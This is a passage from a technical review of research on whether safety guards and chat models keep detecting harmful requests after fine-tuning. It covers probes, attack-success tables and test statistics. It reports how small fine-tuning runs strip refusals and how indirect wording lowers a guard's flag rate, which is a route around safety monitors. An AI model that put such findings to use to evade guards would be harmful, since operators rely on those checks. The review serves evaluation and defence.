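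Tsatsos found the same problem in probes carried over from base models to their successors. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the words. On an independent prompt set, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that only sounded harmful.

Lee and colleagues built a harder test from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, all taken from PKU-SafeRLHF. The bag-of-words classifier's AUROC on these prompts was only 0.834–0.846. They trained six chat models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which typically cut refusals from over 90% to a few per cent. They then applied frozen probes at four depths in each model, with three seeds. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and beat the bag-of-words classifier in 67 of 72 results. The probes therefore still ranked most harmful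 prompts above harmless ones, even after training meant to remove refusals.

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the probes were fitted to the original model's hidden states for the same 400 prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the team repeated the test with separate prompts for fitting and testing. AUROC was then 0.824–0.942, compared with 0.813 for the bag-of-words classifier, so at the low end the probe barely outperformed a classifier that used only the prompts' words.

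The old thresholds did much worse than the rankings. Their accuracy was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 cases, on a balanced set where guessing gives 0.50. Accuracy was lowest where the scores had moved furthest. In the test with separate prompts, resetting the threshold using only harmless prompts raised average accuracy from 0.60 to 0.71.

Lee and colleagues also measured base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. Probes fitted on three of them had AUROCs of 0.907–0.944 on the same prompts, compared with 0.946–0.976 for the chat models built from them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions and found no systematic improvement in how well probes detected harmfulness. But in all 18 pairs, the feed-forward modules, one of the two main parts of each layer, contributed more to refusal words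 on harmful prompts in the chat version.

The separation therefore comes mostly from pretraining, so it is less surprising that 200 steps of fine-tuning leave it in place. This also limits what its persistence can show, because a base model that had never learned to refuse anything would do well on the same test.

Measurements of refusal are also uncertain. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 outputs with both a list of refusal phrases and Llama Guard 3, and the two methods gave different results for 9,653, or about one in nine. In 92% of those cases, the output contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard 3 rated it safe. Counting every safe output as a refusal would therefore overstate how often these models refuse. Cao and colleagues used a separate label for deflections, which makes such cases visible.

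### Why refusals break and return so easily

Guo and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when its refusals fail. They took Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each in its standard chat version and two versions with extra refusal training, and fine-tuned each version on as few as 100 examples from Alpaca. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts whose answers a judge model labelled unsafe.

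| Model | Before | After 100 examples, all weights trained | After 100 examples, LoRA | After 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, standard | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
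| Qwen2.5, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The dramatic figures come from training all the weights. With 100 examples, LoRA did far less damage and slightly lowered attack success in the two standard models. Choosing Alpaca examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety also helped, but training all the weights on them still left attack success above 52%.

To explain the fragility, Guo and colleagues used Fisher information, here a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights (not the Fisher score for separation). For each prompt x and target answer y, they calculated the gradient g of the log-probability of y, and averaged over N prompts:

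F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

Each eigenvalue λ of F measures how sensitive the model's output distribution is to a small step in the corresponding direction. In theory, a small step of length α changes the distribution by about ½λα², so if λbecomes eleven times as large, the same step has eleven times the effect. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

They calculated F for refusals of 100 harmful prompts and, for comparison, for correct answers to 100 science questions. In the original Llama, sensitivity was concentrated in fewer directions for refusals than for science answers. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science. Extra refusal training reduced the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix, compared with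 1.2 for science. The team concluded that a narrow pathway near the output routes harmful requests to refusals, and that ordinary fine-tuning easily disrupts it.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. The formula for the effect of a small step assumes that the answers y are sampled from the model's own distribution, but the experiment used fixed refusals. The gradient for a refusal is small when the model already gives it nearly all the probability, and usually larger once the model has stopped refusing. Refusal training would then lower the measured sharpness, and anything that made the model stop refusing would raise it again. The rise in the last layer may therefore be a result of failed refusals as much as a cause of them.

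Two further tests used hidden states at the position where the reply begins. In the first, called a logit lens, the team applied the model's final output step to the hidden state of every layer to see which words scored highest there. They compared the top-scoring refusal word with the top-scoring compliance word. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher.

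The second test was activation patching. Guo and colleagues ran the same harmful prompt through the model before and after fine-tuning, and copied one layer's hidden state from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance words. They took this as evidence that the last layer causes the change in behaviour. However, only the final output step comes after that layer, so copying its state nearly copies the model's answer. The patch would work almost as well if the change had begun in a much earlier layer. In the models tested by Cao and colleagues, versions with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

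Retraining on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without retraining, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues argue that so little data could not have taught the model what is harmful, so that knowledge must have survived fine-tuning.

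That is plausible, but a model that refused everything would also score 0%. The team reports no refusal rates for harmless requests after recovery. Its logit-lens and patching tests also used only harmful prompts, so they show that the model can still produce refusals, but not whether it refuses only harmful requests. Besides weakening safety, training all the weights on 100 examples lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 14 to 16 points, and Qwen's by 3 to 5.

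### What the studies establish together

The three studies show that a chat model can lose most of its refusals while a linear classifier still ranks harmful requests well above harmless ones. Cao and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they compare many models whose refusals weakened with many whose refusals held. Lee and colleagues show that the ranking also largely survives training on harmful data, but that much of it comes from pretraining and some from wording alone. The quick recovery that Guo and colleagues report is consistent with the ranking surviving but does not prove it. No model in these studies showed the complete collapse reported for Granite Guardian.

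Two smaller studies reached similar conclusions. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plotted the hidden states of Llama 3 8B before and after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups, while a measure of the model's tendency to comply rose considerably. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reported that audio models still detected harmful speech after they had stopped refusing it. The argument relies partly on the audio encoder, which was frozen during training. The encoder's output for a given recording could not change, so it is little evidence of whether the later layers still distinguish harmful speech. The paper also asserts that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both detection and refusal, which the results from the 138 text models contradict.

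Cao and colleagues recommend reporting a frozen probe's result beside the refusal rate of every fine-tuned model. A tester who probed only the answer position would conclude that the model was losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, while one who probed only the content position would see no change. For chat models, reporting both positions avoids either mistake.

### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

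None of this shows that the models use the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property of interest, and that later layers may not use what it detects.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They split the model's hidden states into thousands of components and ranked them twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing components that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's true-or-false answer for 13–27% of statements. Removing components that ranked highly mainly for probe alignment changed 6% of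 answers, and removing random ones changed 1%.

A representation can also affect a model's output even when a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image models that count objects. Replacing the parts of the representation that covered the objects changed the model's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

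Some evidence suggests that chat models use their representation of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the source of the idea of reading two positions, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. These experiments tested how the two directions work in general, and don't show whether a model whose refusals have weakened still uses the information that a probe finds at the content position.

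Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The change at the answer position may cause the weaker refusals, or both may result from some other change. One test would be to move a fine-tuned model's hidden states at the answer position back along the probe's direction by the amount they had shifted, leaving everything else unchanged. If the shift causes the weaker refusals, the model should again refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An equally large push in a random direction should not restore the refusals.

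## Does latent separation add anything to a guard's own verdicts?

Latent separation is harder to measure than the flag rate, so it should tell the tester something extra. The case for measuring it assumes that separation contains information the verdicts don't, that it changes before they do, and that a fall in it predicts failures on harmful prompts outside the test set. Experiments on guards give some support to the idea that hidden states contain more information than the verdict. The evidence that separation changes first comes from chat models, and nobody appears to have tested whether it predicts other failures in guards.

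### The verdict is a reading of the last layer

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state at the answer position, mainly by rescaling it to a standard length. It then takes the dot product of the result with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. These products, called logits, determine the tokens' probabilities. For a guard that writes `safe` or `unsafe`, the difference between the two logits is the verdict score:

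verdict score = (u_unsafe − u_safe) · n(h) = log(P(unsafe) / P(safe))

Here h is the hidden state, n(h) is its normalised version, and u_unsafe and u_safe are the vectors stored for the first token of each verdict. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the same formula without the normalisation.

The formula is a linear probe whose direction, u_unsafe − u_safe, comes from the guard itself. The probe's d' and AUROC on the normalised states equal those of the verdict scores, so a tester can calculate them from token probabilities without reading any hidden states. Separation along this direction therefore adds no information to the verdict scores, though it does add some to the flag rate, which depends only on whether each score is above the threshold.

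The Fisher score measures distance in every direction, so it can differ from the verdict scores without being more useful. Suppose the normalised class means are 13 apart at the last layer, 5 along the verdict direction and 12 at right angles to it. If fine-tuning removes the separation along the verdict direction, harmful and harmless prompts get the same average verdict score, but the distance between the means falls only to 12. If it removes the separation at right angles instead, the distance falls to 5, but every verdict can stay the same.

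This casts doubt on Hossain and colleagues' explanation of WildGuard's lost refusals. Because WildGuard's Fisher score did not fall, they attribute the loss to the guard's decision function rather than its hidden states. But only the normalisation and the stored token vectors come after the last layer, and the LoRA adapters changed neither. If the researchers measured hidden states at the answer position, those states must have moved in a direction that affects the output without lowering the Fisher score.

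### Where hidden states and verdicts differ

The formula doesn't cover the content position or earlier layers, where a guard may hold information that doesn't affect its verdict. Jiao and Anderson looked for such information in three guards: Llama Guard 3 8B, Qwen3Guard 4B and AgentDoG 4B, which specialises in AI agents. They used records of agents calling software tools.

They took 180 pairs from TraceSafe, a benchmark of such records. Within each pair, the messages and the agent's final action were identical, and only the description of the tool that the agent called differed. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's name and password. The safe version labels the tool's two inputs `username` and `password`, while the unsafe version labels them `u` and `p` and explains neither.

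The guards' verdict scores ranked the unsafe record above the safe one no more often than chance. The researchers also computed the average difference between unsafe and safe hidden states at each layer and used it to rank held-out pairs. This method ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly inside the guards and up to 98% inside general-purpose models. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last. As a control, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent did not call. Accuracy in a general-purpose model was then near chance (54%), so the method doesn't simply detect a badly described tool somewhere in the record.

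It is debatable whether the guards should have flagged these records. TraceSafe treats a vague tool description as a hazard, but a content guard's policy usually doesn't cover it, and the researchers did not rerun the agents to see whether anything went wrong. The gap is much smaller on harmful content, which content guards learn to flag. The guards' verdict scores ranked over 70% of 258 pairs of agent records correctly, and the best layer of Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose model, reached 73%.

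Another of their experiments is closer to the case of a fine-tuned guard. They trained all the weights of two general-purpose models to write `safe` or `unsafe` for agent records. They then used the same data to train a classifier on the resulting guards' hidden states from several layers. The table gives F1, averaged over both classes and six benchmarks.

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
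| Linear probe on the original model | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Multi-layer classifier on the original model | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Verdicts of the fine-tuned guard | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Multi-layer classifier on the fine-tuned guard | 86.5 | 87.0 |

The classifier beat the fine-tuned guards' own verdicts by 2.3 and 1.2 points, so a little information seems to be missing from the verdicts. Some of the gain may come from a better threshold, because F1 depends on the threshold. For the released guards, choosing a threshold for each benchmark raised Qwen3Guard's average from 38.4 to 54.4 and Llama Guard 3's from 52.2 to 60.9.

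*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIREN, a detector that applies a similar idea to ordinary prompts and replies. SIREN fits a probe to each layer's hidden states, averaged over all the tokens, and keeps the coordinates with the largest weights. It then gives more weight to the layers whose probes worked best and passes the combined values to a small neural network. On seven benchmarks, SIREN had an average F1 of 86.7 with hidden states from Qwen3 4B and 86.3 with those from Llama 3.1 8B. The guards built from those two models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, scored 83.4 and 77.0.

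However, SIREN uses the hidden states of general-purpose models, not the guards, and it was trained on the benchmarks' own training data. Its results therefore don't show that a guard's hidden states contain more information than its verdicts. A single-layer probe, which is closer to the usual measure of latent separation, scored only about 79 on Qwen3 4B, below the guard's own score.

Apparent gaps between hidden states and verdicts can also shrink under closer checks. Zhang and colleagues fitted probes on ordinary prompts and applied them to disguised versions. An ordinary significance test suggested that the probes could detect harm under 17 of 19 disguises in one guard and 12 in the other. When the researchers accounted for differences in prompt length, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Of 100 harmful prompts in one disguise, Llama Guard 3 passed 17 that the probe marked as harmful, and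 WildGuard passed 23. These counts fell to 8 and 7 when the researchers tested the probe only on prompts whose plain versions they had not used to fit it.

In other cases, the hidden states and the verdict fail together. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness with the same intent. As the wording became less direct, Qwen3Guard flagged fewer requests, and the harm reading in its hidden states fell too. Karne then added the average difference between the hidden states for blunt and indirect wording to the hidden states for the indirect requests. Among the indirect requests that a chat model was willing to answer, the share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. Explicit wording seems to drive both the reading and the verdict, so the reading adds little information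 beyond the verdict here.

### Whether separation changes first

A continuous measure can show a decline before the flag rate does. Suppose a guard's verdict scores on harmful prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and it flags every prompt that scores above 0. If fine-tuning lowers the mean to 2, the flag rate falls from almost 100% to 98%, which a test on 100 prompts could easily miss. Lowering the mean by another 2 would reduce the flag rate to 50%.

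The verdict scores would show this decline without any hidden states. Latent separation would give an early warning of its own only if it changed before the verdict scores, not just before the flag rate. The published claims of early warning instead compare latent separation with ratings of the output text. All of them concern chat models except the claim by Hossain and colleagues, who report no measurements taken during training.

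In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed chat models through preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies. Their measure tracks hidden states during a conversation and compares how sharply they turn away from the region of harmless conversations. When training favoured safe replies, one version of the measure changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, with a median lead of 4.4 training steps, and another did so in 64% of runs, with a lead of 1.4 steps. Neither version had a clear lead over the share of unsafe replies, which is closer to what an operator wants to prevent. When training favoured harmful replies, the measure changed before the models' behaviour in about 76% of runs.

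Even a lead of several steps would help only a team that checked the model every few steps. This kind of preference training is also meant to change safety, so the timing may differ when a guard learns from harmless data.

Other results suggest that latent separation gives less early warning, or none. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, changes in its hidden states closely tracked the rise in attack success. In the chat models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data, separation at the answer position fell early, but compliance with harmful requests was already rising.

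### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, report the clearest case of separation falling while behaviour stays steady. Their Alignment Quality Index combines two standard measures of how well data form clusters. Let n be the number of hidden states, D the distance between the two class means, and W the sum of the squared distances from each hidden state to its class mean. For two classes of equal size, the measures are

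Xie–Beni index = W / (nD²)

Calinski–Harabasz index = (n − 2) × (nD²/4) / W

A lower Xie–Beni index means better separation, so the formula for the Alignment Quality Index inverts it:

AQI = λ × (1 / Xie–Beni) + (1 − λ) × Calinski–Harabasz

The default for λ is 0.5. With two classes of equal size, the Calinski–Harabasz index is exactly (n − 2)/4 times the inverted Xie–Beni index, so the two terms provide the same information. Borah and colleagues intend them to measure different things: Xie–Beni the compactness of the classes, and Calinski–Harabasz their overall separation. With 1,000 hidden states, the Calinski–Harabasz term is about 250 times as large as the Xie–Beni term.

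The inverted Xie–Beni index is the squared distance between the class means divided by the average squared spread, which is roughly four times the square of the Fisher score. The Alignment Quality Index therefore shares the Fisher score's main weakness, because extra spread in directions unrelated to harm lowers both.

The hidden states come from a prompt and a reply together. Borah and colleagues combine the layers using weights they trained to separate the safe and unsafe classes. They warn that one extreme hidden state can distort the index, and that the same value can mean different things in different models.

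To see how harmless training affects the index, the researchers took a version of Llama 2 7B Chat with extra preference training and fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

| | Before ShareGPT | After ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Quality Index | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| G-Eval score | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Judge score | 0.80 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the index detects a decline before the outputs get worse. But they compare only two versions of one chat model and don't show that its outputs got worse later. G-Eval uses GPT-4 to rate replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the judge scores are also broad ratings. Neither measures a model's refusal rate or a guard's flag rate. If the model refused fewer harmful requests but answered ordinary ones better, both scores could stay the same.

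Another problem is that the safe and unsafe prompts differ in subject and style as well as in harm. Borah and colleagues built their set, LITMUS, from 5,000 one-line prompts of each kind. The safe ones come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The unsafe ones come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, OpenAI's moderation prompts and HateCheck, a set of examples for testing hate-speech detectors. Training on ShareGPT could therefore lower the index by changing how the model represents exam questions, without affecting how it represents harm.

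The index also varies greatly with the prompts, even for the same model. The preference-trained model that scored 0.85 in the main test scored 0.40 on adversarial prompts. That 0.45 difference is more than twice the drop after fine-tuning on ShareGPT.

### Why the index and the frozen probes seem to conflict

In the ShareGPT test, separation fell while the behavioural scores held steady. In Cao and colleagues' chat models, refusals fell while a frozen probe's separation at the content position held steady. Both results could be right because the two teams measured different things.

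Extra spread at right angles to a frozen probe's direction would lower the index but leave the probe's d' unchanged. If the published index values are a simple rescaling of the formula, increasing the overall spread by about 12% would lower the index from 0.85 to 0.68, even if the class means didn't move.

Cao and colleagues also took their readings at single input tokens, before the model had written anything, whereas the index uses the prompt and reply together. A change in how the model represents replies could therefore lower the index without affecting the reading at the content position. The index may behave more like a reading at the answer position, where Cao and colleagues did find a loss of separation.

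The layer weights could contribute too. If Borah and colleagues learned them on the original model and kept them for the fine-tuned one, the weights would favour the original, much as choosing the best layer on the test prompts does.

The behavioural results are even harder to compare, because one is a broad quality rating and the other is a count of harmful requests answered. Cao and colleagues also tested far more fine-tuned models, so their finding is less likely to depend on one training run.

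Calculating both measures on the same models would settle much of this. Cao and colleagues have released their probes, request lists and training settings, and Borah and colleagues their code for the index. A team could repeat some of the fine-tuning runs and check whether the index falls in models whose frozen probes still work, and whether it falls further when refusals weaken.

### Predicting failures on other prompts

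Latent separation would be most useful if it revealed failures that the test prompts miss. For example, after fine-tuning, a guard might still flag every fraud prompt in a test but miss fraud requests worded differently. A drop in latent separation on those test prompts might give the operator a reason to look further.

To find out, a team would need to fine-tune several guards many times, with different data and random seeds. It would measure each guard's separation, verdict scores and flag rate on one set of prompts. It would also measure the flag rate on harmful prompts from other sources, at a matched false alarm rate throughout. The team would then predict the drop in flag rate on the new prompts from the verdict scores and original flag rate alone, and check whether adding separation improves the prediction for a guard that wasn't used to fit it. The most informative cases would be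 guards whose flag rate on the original prompts had barely changed, because they would pass an ordinary test.

No published study of guards appears to have done this. Hossain and colleagues tested three guards, with one ordinary fine-tuning run each, which is far too few.

Two studies of chat models come closer to answering this question. Cao and colleagues used the frozen probe at the answer position to distinguish harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered from those it refused. The median AUROC was 0.70–0.96 on the fine-tuned models' hidden states, depending on the original model, and 0.45–0.68 on the original models' hidden states for the same requests. The probe's scores from before fine-tuning would therefore have been poor predictors of which requests the fine-tuned model would answer. The scores from after fine-tuning were more informative, but the researchers tested them on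 requests whose answers they already had, not on a new set.

Lin and colleagues ranked more than 40 chat models by their hidden-state measure and compared that ranking with one from 21 types of adversarial test, with over 7,000 cases in total. The rankings agreed well, though somewhat less well as they added more models. Their method used less than 1% of the tokens that the adversarial tests needed, so it may be an efficient substitute for them. But a short refusal test might rank the models just as well, and comparing different models does not show whether a change within one model predicts new failures.

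Karne's results give a reason to doubt that latent separation adds anything. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 40% when the same requests were indirect. A tester who used only blunt prompts would find an excellent flag rate and probably clear separation too, because the guard's internal harm reading is also higher for blunt wording. The tester would need indirect prompts to find the weakness with either measure, and the flag rate alone would then be enough.

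## Choosing the test prompts and how many are needed

A test on 20 prompts can detect only very large changes. Before fine-tuning, Granite Guardian refused 17 of Hossain and colleagues' 20 harmful prompts, or 85%. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates compatible with that result, is 64% to 95%. After fine-tuning, it refused none, which gives an interval of 0% to 16%. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, but a failed run could.

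LlamaGuard's rise from 5% to 15%, by contrast, is a change from one refusal to three. Fisher's exact test (unrelated to the Fisher score) gives a p-value of about 0.60, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 60% of the time if fine-tuning had no effect.

For a rate p measured on n prompts, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

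The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable on small tests. It gives 69% to 101% for 17 refusals out of 20 and has zero width for 0 refusals out of 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

### Comparing verdicts prompt by prompt

In a before-and-after test, both guards judge the same prompts. McNemar's test uses this pairing, while Fisher's test treats the two results as if they came from different prompts. McNemar's test counts the prompts that only the original guard flagged (losses) and those that only the fine-tuned guard flagged (gains). Prompts with the same verdict both times carry no information about a difference. The exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, treats each changed verdict as a coin toss, since losses and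 gains would be equally likely if fine-tuning made no overall difference.

WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, and Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.04 for that drop. If the later refusal was on one of the original seven prompts, six prompts lost their refusal and none gained one, and McNemar's test gives 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. If it was on a different prompt, seven lost their refusal and one gained one, and McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.07. The published totals fit both cases, so a tester should publish the verdict on every prompt.

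### Sample sizes

Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall in the flag rate from 90% to 85%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of prompts as

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / fall²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. V is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts. If each guard judges its own set of prompts, V = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175, and each guard needs about 680 prompts.

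If both guards judge the same prompts, V is approximately the share of verdicts that change. With 6% lost and 1% gained, that share is 0.07 and the test needs about 220 prompts. The saving depends on how often the guards agree:

| Verdicts lost | Verdicts gained | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 160 |
| 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 690 |

The last row is what the tester would expect if the two guards' verdicts were unrelated, and there pairing saves nothing. In 40 comparisons among five open language models, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15. A pilot run can estimate the share of changed verdicts. The tester can then turn the formula round, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) does, to find the smallest fall that a given set can detect with 80% power:

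detectable fall = 2.80 × √(share of changed verdicts / N)

Some power calculators give the number of prompts per model for an unpaired test, which users may mistakenly multiply by one minus the correlation between the models' results. Kotawala shows that with G*Power, a common calculator, this gives about half the right number. For a fall from 65% to 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

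These numbers apply only if the prompts are an independent random sample of the prompts the operator cares about, which public test sets rarely are. They also require a single comparison, planned in advance, and verdicts that don't vary from run to run. The exact version of McNemar's test is slightly conservative. Its median power in Kotawala's simulations was 76%, compared with the 80% predicted by the formula, so 220 is a minimum.

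Near-duplicates reduce the effective number of prompts. If prompts come in groups of m, and the changes in verdict within a group have a correlation of r, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many prompts as if they were all independent. With five rewordings of each request and a correlation of 0.5, 220 prompts are equivalent to about 73 independent ones. Exact repeats have a correlation of 1, so the 20 harmless questions that Hossain and colleagues repeated to fill 40 places count as 20.

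Failing to find a significant fall doesn't show that the guard is unharmed. Suppose 220 prompts produce eight losses and four gains. McNemar's p-value is 0.39, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1. An operator who can't accept a 5-point fall needs more prompts.

The test needs a similar number of harmless prompts, because the tester uses them to match the two guards' false alarm rates. A rate of 5% has a Wilson interval of 2% to 11% on 100 prompts and about 4% to 7% on 1,000.

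### How prompt sets inflate separation

More prompts make a measurement more precise, but they don't help if it measures the wrong thing. Testers usually take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, which differ in topic, length and style as well as in harm. Any of these differences can raise a probe's accuracy or a Fisher score.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on chat models' hidden states. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. But a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Alpaca and on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, caught only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases scored 84–100% on the original collections.

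The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified only 9–25% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites, the probes classified 96–98% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually worded.

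Those accuracies depend on a fixed threshold, which may have been in the wrong place for the new prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured ranking as well, on 18 collections of ordinary prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and other attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 when its training data included every collection, and 0.912 when Fomin left out each collection in turn and tested the probe on it. The difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four chat models. The probes still ranked unfamiliar prompts much better than chance, but less well than the usual test suggests.

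A separate classifier identified a prompt's source collection from the hidden states 89% of the time. Eleven of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was enough to label their prompts correctly. Mixed collections had the problem too, and none of the seven standard corrections that Fomin tried eliminated it. The tester therefore has to address the problem when choosing the prompts.

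This bias remains even when the same prompts are run before and after fine-tuning. If a guard separates the two classes by style, its retention can stay near 1 even after it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Separation can also fall just because training has changed how the guard represents the subject or style of the harmless prompts, as with the exam questions in LITMUS.

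### Better prompt sets

The most direct remedy is to write prompts in matched pairs that share a topic, a length and most of their words but differ in intent. For example, "How do I disable a hotel smoke alarm before setting a fire?" could go with "How do I test a hotel smoke alarm before opening a floor?" People should check the labels, especially if a language model wrote the pairs. Matching only length isn't enough because the two halves can still use different words, as they could in the equal-length check by Cao and colleagues.

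A word-count baseline, like the bag-of-words classifier that Lee and colleagues used, shows how much vocabulary alone can explain. The tester trains it on the same prompts and reports its AUROC beside the probe's. The baseline doesn't read the guard's hidden states, so its score is the same before and after fine-tuning. If the probe's score drops to that level, the prompts no longer give evidence that the guard represents harm.

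Testing the probe on sources not used to fit it, as Fomin did, catches differences in style that a word count misses. Each of these sources should contain both harmful and harmless prompts, or the probe can again succeed by identifying the source. When the tester splits the prompts into a fitting set and a test set, both halves of a matched pair, or all the rewordings of one request, belong in the same set.

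### Results that depend on the benchmark and the evaluator

Even a large, careful test can lead to a different conclusion than another test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues examined this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), using four chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They fine-tuned each model on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings and tested it after each of five epochs.

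The test set contained 1,840 harmful prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the evaluation set of BeaverTails, 500 with clearly harmful intent from another part of BeaverTails, and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 classified each reply as harmful or not. For models trained on Alpaca, these results were compared with those from SORRY-Bench's evaluator, which checks whether the model complied.

The choice of benchmark could reverse the result. After training on GSM8K's maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on the BeaverTails prompts with harmful intent. Small reversals could be due to chance, since a rate of 5% on 500 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%, but the researchers describe the SORRY-Bench rate after training as well below the original.

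The two evaluators' results could also move in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth epochs of training Llama 3.2 1B on Alpaca, Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer replies as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench evaluator classified more as compliant. Both results could be correct, because a reply can comply with a request without containing anything harmful.

Other results were probably errors by the judge. Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, taught the models to answer with a single letter, and they often did the same on the safety prompts. Llama Guard 3 classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. In the versions that scored best on ARC, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the larger one. The researchers recommend measuring whether replies are coherent as well as safe.

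If a guard still writes readable verdicts, only a parser is needed to extract them, which removes most of the disagreement between evaluators. The results still depend on the benchmark, because its labels determine which verdicts count as correct. A tester should therefore use at least two sources of harmful prompts and report the results for each separately.

### Several training runs

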